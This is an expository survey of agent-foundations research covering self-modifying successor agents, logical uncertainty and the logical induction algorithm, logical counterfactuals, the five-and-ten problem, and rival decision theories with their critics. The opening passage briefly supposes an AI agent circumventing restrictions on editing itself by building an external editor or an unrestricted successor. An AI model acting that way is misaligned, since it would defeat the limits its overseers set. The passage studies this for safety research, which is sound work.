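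They rejected it because no such boundary exists in the physical world. An agent's code is stored in hardware, which is a physical object like any other, and installing a new processor moves something across the boundary. An agent that may not edit a certain part of itself could build an external machine that edits it, or build a separate agent without the restriction. Requiring a full safety proof for every such construction would bring back the same obstacle each time. The fixed level is most convincing for a system that has little opportunity to build things, and least convincing for the superintelligent agents that researchers in the program were mainly worried about.

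Abram Demski, who later took up the work on successors, also worried about trained systems, whose inner workings nobody designed. Even if a system's outer layer is fixed, training may have produced an agent inside it with its own inclination to self-improve. By then Demski had lost interest in the logical approach to successors, though he still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents. He thought it more promising to prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, under assumptions as reasonable as possible, than to demand a proof that every action is safe.

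## Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics

An agent that does not insist on proof still needs a measure of how much to trust a mathematical claim. Soares and Fallenstein explain the problem with a box that has one input chute and two output chutes. The box contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of the output chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box may be unsure where the ball will come out, and ordinary probability theory can handle that uncertainty. But someone with the full plans of the machine may be just as unsure, because tracing the ball past every lever would take a week. That person is logically uncertain, meaning that the answer follows from what they know but they have not worked it out. An agent is in this position whenever it asks what a piece of software will do or where a plan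 will lead.

Thinking harder reduces uncertainty about unproved mathematics, even without new observations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a hidden coin with the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, because thought alone can settle whether the digit is even but not how the coin landed. Mathematicians already make estimates about unsettled questions. A post on a mathematics blog, *logical uncertainty and logica* (2016), gives the example of the Cohen-Lenstra heuristics, which assign probabilities to statements about the class number, a whole number attached to each of certain number systems. The post then raises the question of what would make such an assignment reasonable.

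### Why ordinary probability theory does not help

By the laws of probability, if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That is a truth of arithmetic, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a reasoner who obeys the laws must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must give 7 a probability of zero. Someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly give 7 a probability of about 10%, which violates the laws in either case. I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950.

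The usual argument for obeying these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know a single logical fact. For example, if I sell a 10-cent ticket that pays \$1 when the digit is 7, a bookmaker who has computed the digit knows whether to buy it. So by this argument, a rational person must know every consequence of their beliefs. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed enforcing the laws only for implications that the reasoner has already proved. This is less demanding, but it leaves open what probability to assign before there is a proof, which is when the reasoner needs one.

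### Distributions over complete theories

Logicians had meanwhile worked out how a reasoner with unlimited time should assign probabilities to sentences. In 1964 Haim Gaifman gave conditions for a *coherent* assignment. Every theorem gets probability 1, every sentence that the axioms refute gets 0, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. Such an assignment amounts to a probability distribution over complete theories, each of which is a consistent set of answers to every question the language can express. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the theories in which it is true. Peano arithmetic leaves some questions open, so it has many completions, and the probability is divided among them.

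A limited reasoner cannot tell which sets of answers are consistent. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that it could begin with every set that looks consistent so far and discard each one when it finds a contradiction. It would still need initial weights, which they call a logical prior. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed an attractive one in 2013. It gives a sentence probability 0 or 1 only when a proof settles the sentence, and it generalizes from examples as Gaifman had recommended. As the reasoner confirms cases of a statement of the form "for every number $x$, ...", eventually covering every case, its belief in the general statement approaches certainty.

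Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in the same year that no program can approximate Hutter's prior, even one that may revise its answers forever, as long as they converge. They showed that the same is true of any prior that has those two features and is coherent, even in a very weak sense. The reason is easiest to see in the extreme case of a coherent reasoner that applies Gaifman's rule to every statement, including those with "for every" and "there exists" nested many layers deep. It is certain of simple facts such as 2 + 3 = 5, so it becomes certain of every true generalization about such facts, then of every true generalization about those, and so on. It ends with the right answer to every question about whole numbers, and no program can converge on all of those answers.

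One requirement had to be dropped, and Garrabrant and colleagues dropped Gaifman's rule. Demski had already published a computable method in 2012 whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. But coherence in the limit puts very little constraint on the probabilities a reasoner assigns at any given time. A program that gave every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof, then switched to 1, would eventually be right about every theorem but would never predict one before proving it.

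### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the Dutch book argument but limited the bookmaker to strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out. Their reasoner may lose some money to people who know more mathematics, but it must not lose an unlimited amount to any such strategy. MIRI's *New paper* (September 2016) announced the result as a computable, though inefficient, algorithm that outpaces deduction.

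The setting is a market that opens once a day, forever. Each sentence has a share worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price. The price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence, so 75 cents means 75%.

A *deductive process* produces a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day $n$ contains everything that Peano arithmetic proves in at most $n$ characters. Each day has many plausible worlds, which are ways of marking every sentence true or false that agree with that day's list and with the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". Each plausible world assigns a value to any collection of shares.

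A *trader* is a program that places an order each day, after seeing the prices so far. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents and a share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader that can do some arithmetic and estimates the probability of Goldbach's conjecture at below 98% might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2", sell three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sell one of Goldbach's conjecture. The order costs \$3.60 − \$0.15 − \$0.98 = \$2.47. Once the list includes 1 + 1 = 2, the order is worth \$4 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and \$3 if it is true, so the trader is ahead by at least 53 cents in every plausible world.

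Write $T_i$ for everything the trader gains and pays on day $i$, and $W(\ldots)$ for its value in world $W$. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of numbers

$$W(T_1 + T_2 + \cdots + T_n), \quad \text{for all days } n \text{ and all worlds } W \text{ plausible on day } n,$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a fixed sum and can come to look as rich as you like. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. "Efficient" means that the time the trader needs to write its order for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain, this one criterion implies a whole range of properties that one would want in a bounded reasoner.

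### One trader, with numbers

Suppose the theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \varphi_3, \ldots$ are easy to write down but hard to prove, and the proof of $\varphi_n$ is added to the list on day $2^n$. If the market always prices $\varphi_n$ at 80 cents on day $n$, every share is underpriced, since it will eventually be worth \$1.

An impatient trader buys one share every day. By day 100 it has spent \$80, and the list contains only $\varphi_1$ to $\varphi_6$. The list doesn't rule out that the other 94 sentences are all false, which would leave the trader \$74 down. This possible loss grows without bound because the trader buys shares much faster than proofs arrive. The trader therefore does not exploit the market, even though each purchase is a good one.

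A patient trader buys a share only after the previous sentence it bought has appeared on the list. It buys $\varphi_1$ on day 1 (proved on day 2), then $\varphi_2$ (proved on day 4), $\varphi_4$ (proved on day 16) and $\varphi_{16}$ (proved on day 65,536). Each purchase earns 20 cents, and the trader never has more than 80 cents at stake. Its profit grows without bound, so this market is not a logical inductor.

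A logical inductor must therefore stop underpricing these theorems. Its price for $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ has to approach \$1, although the proof will not appear until day $2^n$. Prices come to reflect the pattern long before deduction can confirm each case. But the patient trader makes money very slowly. After its first 80 cents of profit, it does not earn the next 20 until day $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with almost 20,000 digits. "Without limit" does not specify how fast profits must grow, and this becomes a serious weakness later.

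Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the list contains "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", but neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ is provable. Ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost \$5 together, and in every plausible world they are worth at least \$10. The trader can find this opportunity without estimating how likely either sentence is, by checking that the two prices add up to less than \$1.

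### How the algorithm sets the prices

It isn't obvious that any computable market can satisfy the criterion, since there are infinitely many efficient traders and none of them may be able to exploit the market. The construction has three parts.

The first part sets a budget. For each trader and each whole number $b$, the algorithm scales down the trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than $b$ dollars in any plausible world. If the trader would have stayed within that budget anyway, its orders don't change.

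The algorithm then combines all the budgeted traders into a single firm. It numbers the efficient traders 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives trader $k$ with budget $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$. These weights shrink fast enough that the traders' combined losses can never exceed \$2. If any single trader could exploit the market, its weighted gains would grow without limit while the others lost at most \$2, so the firm would exploit the market too. The algorithm therefore only needs to produce a market that the firm cannot exploit.

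Finally, the algorithm looks at the firm's order for the day, which says how much the firm would buy or sell at any given prices, and searches for prices at which it cannot win. Picture a rule that adjusts a trial set of prices. If the firm would buy a sentence, raise its price, up to a maximum of \$1. If the firm would sell, lower the price, down to a minimum of zero:

$$\text{new price} = \max\big(0, \min(1,\ \text{old price} + \text{shares the firm would buy})\big).$$

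Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only what costs \$1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot make a profit in any world. The algorithm tries fractions as prices, one set after another, until it finds a set close enough to the unchanged one that the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The firm's total gain therefore stays below \$1. This search makes the prices computable, unlike the self-referring probabilities of 2013.

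Brouwer's theorem applies only if orders vary continuously with prices, so traders may not switch abruptly from buying to selling. Without that rule, no price would balance buying and selling for a sentence that means "my price today is below 50 cents". At any price under 50 cents the sentence is true and everyone should buy, and at 50 cents or more it is false and everyone should sell. A trader that has to change its order gradually will pass through some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

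### What a logical inductor gets right

Most of the theorems have the same kind of proof. If the market lacked the property in question, some efficient trader could exploit it.

The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing back above 60, a trader could earn at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are also coherent in Gaifman's sense, which justifies calling them probabilities.

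*Timely learning* covers much more than lists of theorems. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor learns to give probability near 1 to "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" by day $n$, however long the program would take to run. It also learns to give the three separate answers probabilities that add up to about 1, even when it can't tell which is correct. If a sequence of statements has no pattern that an efficient trader can use, the inductor's probabilities approach the frequency of true statements in the sequence. For very distant digits of π, it gives "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% until it can work out the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start believing new ones before he could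 prove them.

*Calibration* means that about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents are true. The theorem guarantees this if the proportion of true sentences converges, which it may not. Imagine sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a different unpredictable digit of π decides whether each cluster is all true or all false. Fifty cents is the right price for each sentence, yet after a true cluster of a billion, far more than half of the sentences priced at 50 cents have been true. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the running proportion returns to the right figure again and again.

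If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and \$1. Suppose the price sank towards zero. A trader with \$1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price reached 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it reached 25, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar but would collect ever more shares that might each be worth \$1. A stronger theorem covers infinite lists of axioms, such as those of set theory. A logical inductor gives positive probability to all the axioms on such a list being true together, provided the list is consistent and a program can write it out. A reasoner that treated each axiom as an independent coin toss would give that probability zero. Taking a standard prior over computable sequences and updating it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic one by one can't achieve the same result, because that prior gives the complete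 extensions of Peano arithmetic a total probability of zero, so the updated probabilities may be badly behaved.

### Beliefs about itself

A program computes the prices, so mathematical sentences can describe them, and the market prices those sentences too. If the price of some sentence on day $n$ is well inside a given range, the price of the claim "that price is inside the range" approaches \$1. If the sentence's price is well outside the range, the claim's price approaches \$0. If the sentence's price is near an edge of the range, the claim's price may not approach either value.

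Some sentences are designed to cause trouble by referring to their own prices, such as "my price on day $n$ is below 80 cents", with one sentence for each day. As $n$ grows, the prices of these sentences approach 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents they will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that at 10 tomorrow morning you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. Your confidence ought to drop if you become confident that the claim is true and shoot up if you become confident that it is false, so you end up near 80%.

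A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Its current probability for a sentence comes to match its expectation of its future probability, so it is never in the position of expecting to be talked round. More strikingly,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

Roughly, the theorem means that if a logical inductor learned that it would later give $\varphi$ more than 95%, it would give $\varphi$ at least about 95% now. The exact version blurs the threshold slightly, so that the inductor can still distrust its own future probabilities on paradoxical sentences. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proof from trusting its own conclusions even this much. The inductor's trust is approximate and comes from the threat of losing money, and it is the sort of trust that a tiling theorem would need.

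The market prices the consistency of Peano arithmetic in a similar way. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price on day $n$ of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with $f(n)$ symbols or fewer" approaches \$1, provided that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The same holds for stronger theories, including set theory. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", with no limit on proof length, stays below \$1 forever. This gap between the cases and the generalization reflects the loss of Gaifman's rule. The loss seems small for engineering purposes, because a machine will only ever handle proofs of finite length.

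### What the theorems do not guarantee

Nearly all of these results describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity, which is a much more damaging limitation. Changing a logical inductor's prices in any way on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. It could price every sentence at zero for the first million years and still satisfy the criterion. Its early prices can also violate simple logic. On day 17 it might price "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" at 12 cents and $\psi$ alone at 1 cent, which would make the probability of $\varphi$ given $\psi$ 1,200% if the definition did not cap it at 100%.

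No program can calculate, in general, how long to wait before trusting the prices. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of \$1 if the sentence were a theorem. Then you could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below \$1, so for some small enough margin you would eventually see the price fall outside that margin after the named day, showing that it is not a theorem. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can settle this question for every sentence, so the obstacle applies to every possible logical inductor.

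This algorithm is also too slow to be practical, because it simulates a growing number of traders and finds each day's prices by brute force. A stricter limit on the traders' running time, such as $n^2$, would allow a faster market, but its prices would reflect fewer patterns.

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend their logical induction algorithm to be run. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prediction method, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's method, but its idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They hope machine learning will also adopt an idea from logical induction, which is to consult experts that need not predict anything and only point out where the combined forecast contradicts itself.

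The comparison with Shannon's game tree is only partly fair. The game tree identifies the best move in the current position, whereas the logical induction criterion does not define the right probability for any sentence on any day. It can only rule out an endless sequence of probabilities. This is a large gap for a research program meant to justify confidence in a particular machine, and it comes as much from the definition as from the running time.

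*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written to interest mathematicians in the field, still presents logical induction as one answer to the question of what probability an agent should give to a statement it has neither proved nor disproved. Research on the limits of such methods also continues, for instance in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), on what computable inductive logics cannot do.

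A logical inductor cannot choose which questions to spend its computation on. A robot that needs to know by noon whether a bridge will hold cannot make the inductor's market concentrate on bridges. The logical induction criterion also does not settle how to reason from a false premise. A mathematician can sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves without a property called modularity, although in strict logic anything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their method's performance on such questions as "interesting but unclear". An agent whose program determines what it will do must reason from a false premise whenever it considers doing something else, so good probabilities for mathematics are not enough for it to decide how to act.

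## Choosing between actions when only one will ever be taken

The code and inputs of a deterministic program determine its output, just as two numbers determine their sum, so it is logically impossible for the program to take any other action. A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if a given program gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Soares and Fallenstein listed the question of what such claims mean among their open problems, since an agent relies on one whenever it rejects an option.

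Observation cannot settle claims about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The LessWrong post *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that promises to deliver pizza by the shortest route. The pizza takes an hour, and the customer sues, showing the court a route that takes 15 minutes. The robot answers that this route would have taken six hours. Because it never took the route, no delivery record can prove it wrong.

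An agent that can predict its own choice can't use conditional probability to compare its options. The probability of $B$ given $A$ is the probability of both divided by the probability of $A$. If the agent has worked out that it will not take an action, both probabilities are zero, so the action's expected utility is 0/0, which is undefined.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and wants as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a reasonable-looking agent that takes the \$5.

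Write $A$ for the output of the agent's program and $U$ for the output of a second program, the universe, which pays the agent. The universe is as simple as possible: if $A = 10$ it returns 10, and if $A = 5$ it returns 5. The agent has the source code of both programs. It spends a long but limited time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

$$(A = 5 \to U = x) \ \text{ and } \ (A = 10 \to U = y),$$

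where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10.

This looks safe, because the agent takes the smaller bill only after proving that the smaller bill pays more. But let $S$ be the sentence "if $A = 5$ then $U = 5$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$", and follow what happens if $S$ has a proof:

1. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the \$5.
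2. So $A = 5$, and the universe returns 5. The first half of $S$ is true.
3. $A = 10$ is false. In logic, "if $X$ then $Y$" is true whenever $X$ is false, so the second half of $S$ is true as well.
4. So if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true.

This reasoning concerns only two short programs, so it can be carried out in the agent's own theory. The theory therefore proves "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true", and by Löb's theorem it proves $S$. An agent with enough time finds a proof of $S$ and takes the \$5.

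The reasoning contains no false step, and $S$ is true. But the agent would get nothing from the \$10 bill only in the sense that any statement about what happens if it takes the bill is true, because it never does. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, and an agent that runs out of time before it finds the proof does better because it falls back on the \$10.

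The example is slightly biased toward the \$5, because finding a proof can only lead the agent to take that bill. A fairer agent would accept any proof that establishes the payoff of each action, then take the bill with the higher proven payoff. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the \$10, because the genuine proof is very short in such a simple universe. If the universe is instead an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent can find the spurious one first.

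Slight uncertainty about its own behaviour can make the expected utility of an agent's unlikely actions well defined but misleading. People often suggest that a real agent would always have some such uncertainty, if only because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always goes left. It knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong too. It therefore concludes that going right is terrible, regardless of what lies on the right.

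Making the agent occasionally try each action at random gives it experience to learn from, provided that it can't predict when it is about to experiment. This works in many repeated problems, but it fails when somebody reacts to the agent's dispositions. Suppose an interviewer who can read the agent's source code is hiring a security guard. The interviewer can't foresee a random theft and may see no point in punishing one, so the agent's experiments make stealing look beneficial, even though an agent that stole routinely would never get the job.

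Humans take the \$10. Someone who imagines taking the \$5 may think "I'd have to be blind", which is also an absurd counterfactual, but they still take the \$10. The problem looks easy from outside because whoever writes it down has already separated the agent from the universe, so a different agent could be substituted, but an agent inside the universe has no such separation to work with.

### Playing against an exact copy

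A different difficulty appears when the world contains a second copy of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent and its twin sit in separate rooms and reason in exactly the same way. The agent's winnings are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| **Agent defects** | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

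*Causal decision theory* (CDT), one of the two standard theories in philosophy, tells an agent to consider what each action would cause and to hold everything else fixed. Neither player's choice can physically affect the other's. If the agent gives probability $p$ to the twin's cooperating, then

$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p, \qquad EU(\text{defect}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000.$$

Defecting is worth \$1,000 more whatever $p$ is, so the agent defects. The twin makes the same calculation, and each leaves with \$1,000 when both could have had \$1,000,000 by cooperating. The mistake is using the same $p$ in both lines. Two copies of one program with the same inputs cannot give different outputs, so the players can never reach the cells of the table where one cooperates and the other defects.

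The rival theory, *evidential decision theory* (EDT), tells an agent to take the action that it would be happiest to learn it had taken. An EDT agent cooperates, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that its twin will cooperate too. But EDT agents also treat a mere correlation as a reason to act. Suppose smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and usually gives them cancer. An EDT agent that enjoys smoking gives it up, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though quitting does nothing for its health. A CDT agent keeps smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule under which an agent would both cooperate with its twin and keep smoking.

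The twin can also be someone's mental model of the agent. In *Newcomb's problem*, a predictor who is right 99% of the time offers the agent two boxes. A transparent one holds \$1,000. An opaque one holds \$1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already inside them, and it usually gets \$1,000. An agent that predictably takes only the opaque box usually gets \$1,000,000.

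### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in response to early work by Yudkowsky. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* shows how unusual this is. Omega, a being that predicts perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$10. On tails it pays the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have handed over the \$10 on heads. If the coin comes up heads, a UDT agent hands over the \$10 and gets nothing in return, because before the toss it would have wanted to commit to paying.

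CDT and EDT agents refuse, because paying now would only lose them 10 dollars. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss a commitment to pay was worth $\tfrac12(-10) + \tfrac12(100) = 45$ dollars and a commitment to refuse was worth nothing.

Demski and colleagues write Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, as

$$\pi^*(o) = \underset{a \in A_o}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big).$$

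Here $o$ is what the agent observes, and $A_o$ is the set of actions it can then take. $\pi^*$ is its policy, which specifies what it does after each possible observation, and $u$ is its utility. $p$ is the agent's *prior*, its beliefs before the observation. So in the mugging, the agent evaluates "I pay when I see heads" with beliefs that still give tails a probability of one half.

Dai then noticed that UDT 1.0 agents can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of having chosen, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. It knows these payoffs throughout. If it gives probability $q$ to choosing green on the other occasion, pressing green is worth $10q$ and pressing red is worth $5(1-q)$. Whenever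 $q$ is below one third, it presses red. It can do so on both occasions and end up with \$5, with nothing wrong in either calculation taken alone. (If the occasions looked identical to the agent, it would be choosing once for both, and it would press green.)

UDT 1.1 removes the problem by choosing the whole policy together:

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big),$$

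where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies. In the button case it contains four, worth \$10, \$5, \$0 and \$0, and the agent chooses green on both occasions.

Such policies can be useful without a being like Omega. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice gets a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, she would lose nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% every time and she loses 25 cents. A UDT agent hides the low card, so it can keep a secret from someone who understands perfectly how it thinks.

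UDT 1.1 requires the agent to anticipate every situation it might meet, but an agent smaller than its world will come across possibilities it had not thought of. Both formulas also use expected utility conditional on the policy having a certain form. Demski and colleagues justify this by treating $\pi^*$ as a name that the agent uses for its own policy without knowing the details. Once the agent has worked out the details, conditioning on any other policy gives 0/0 again. UDT improves the choice of which beliefs to use but leaves open how to reason about an option that the agent knows it will reject.

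### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares tried to give that reasoning an explicit form. In their *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs it:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big(V \,\Big|\, \mathrm{do}\big(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a\big)\Big).$$

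- $x$ is what the agent has observed, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of its possible actions.
- $P$ is its probability distribution, which covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones.
- $G$ is a graph whose arrows show which facts depend on which others.
- $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x})$ is a variable in the agent's model of the world. It stands for the output of this same formula on these same inputs, and the underlining shows that the actual inputs form part of the variable's name.
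- $\mathrm{do}(\ldots = a)$ means setting that variable to $a$, recalculating everything downstream of it in $G$ and leaving the rest alone.
- $V$ is the utility of the outcome, $\mathbb{E}$ is its expected value, and "argmax" picks the action for which that value is highest.

The formula refers to itself but isn't circular, because the agent can name its output before knowing what the output is. CDT and FDT agents both use the "do" operation, which Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about causes. A CDT agent applies it to the physical movement of its own body, while an FDT agent applies it to the output of its decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on that output and not on the movement, because the predictor worked out what the procedure would do. An FDT agent therefore values taking one box at 99% of \$1,000,000, or \$990,000, and taking both at \$11,000. The lesion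 doesn't depend on the output, so the agent smokes.

FDT agents also do well in cases where CDT and EDT agents both fail. Suppose a driver who detects lies 99% of the time finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift to the city for \$1,000, payable on arrival. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent would see no reason to pay. The driver can usually tell this in advance, and leaves it in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so it usually gets the lift. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, presents the theory and some new counterexamples to its rivals.

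The split between UDT 1.0 and 1.1 appears again here. Yudkowsky and Soares note that they would rather the agent choose a policy than a single action. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) gives a case where this difference matters. A thousand identical agents each know their own serial number. If at least one of them pays \$1 to volunteer, everyone who did not volunteer gets \$1 million. loops believes that agents choosing single actions would all decline. Agents choosing a policy would choose one serial number to volunteer and get nearly all of the money. This works only if they all break the tie between a thousand equally good policies in the same way, and FDT has no rule for breaking ties.

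### Blackmail and the bomb

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a journal that rejected it, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018). Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer wants a single payment of \$1 to keep quiet. Such blackmailers predict very well, though not perfectly, who will pay, and you will never face another. An FDT agent refuses and accepts ruin, because agents who refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

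One commenter answered that FDT agents still do better on average, because a good predictor seldom blackmails them. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better across a population, but he prefers to compare agents facing the same choice, however they got there. A LessWrong user called dxu replied that the person deciding might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, and that refusing makes this more likely. Schwarz responded that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

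Schwarz also offered a case in which FDT agents lead worse lives. Having children would make you miserable, but you value existing, and your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents did not have children, you would probably not exist. So as an FDT agent you have children and are miserable. Heighn, a defender of FDT whose reply appears in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, objects that the comparison is unfair, because making the father a follower of FDT leaves FDT agents with no better option. This objection depends on an independent test of which problems are fair, and Schwarz had already complained that Yudkowsky and Soares did not have one.

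The most extreme case comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs \$100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she had predicted you would choose right. You are the last person in the universe. An FDT agent still takes the left box. It reasons that if it chooses left, the predictor would nearly always have left that box empty, and it would save \$100. This outweighs a $10^{-24}$ chance of burning to death unless burning is at least as bad as losing \$$10^{26}$.

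MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that an agent certain of its situation and of each action's payoff should take the action with the highest payoff. *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* replies that this principle rules out a wide class of desirable behaviour. It certainly rules out paying in the counterfactual mugging, where the agent knows that the coin landed heads and that paying will lose it \$10. Someone who rejects updateless choice will see the bomb case as a refutation, while someone who accepts it will see an unusually bad result of a policy that nearly always saves money.

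For a program about building agents, how to design an agent matters more than what "rational" means. Schwarz concedes that an engineer might sensibly consider how a disposition affects the situations an agent gets into, but he adds that the engineer could get much of the benefit more simply by giving a CDT agent different goals. The agent would cooperate with its twin if it cared about the twin's winnings as much as its own, and it would refuse blackmail if it had a strong enough sense of pride.

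### Whether logical counterfactuals exist

Everyone agrees on what an FDT agent would do in the bomb case, but MacAskill points out that this is unclear in many other cases. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and a predictor bases her prediction only on where you come from. Nothing in her method resembles your decision procedure, so it seems an FDT agent would take both boxes. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill thought that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since the argument for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

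He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might display a minus sign wherever ours displays none, and none where ours has one. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same abroad as here, but the same function in different notation if it means the opposite. On his view, the wires and switches do not determine which interpretation is correct, and an FDT agent's choice would depend on the interpretation.

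In the formula, the graph $G$ has to represent all this. Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote down a version with an operation called "true", which would adjust the agent's beliefs to a world where a given mathematical sentence held. They could not define this operation, so they assumed instead that the agent receives a graph that already shows how changing one mathematical fact would change others. In effect, the twin cooperates because whoever drew the graph included an arrow from the agent's output to the twin's. Pearl had shown how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody had an equivalent method for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares called this gap perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

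One possible way around this problem is for the agent to ask what would happen if it used a different procedure, which doesn't require it to imagine anything impossible. But the predictor has predicted the procedure the agent really uses, so the agent must also imagine that the predictor expected something else from that procedure, and the original problem returns.

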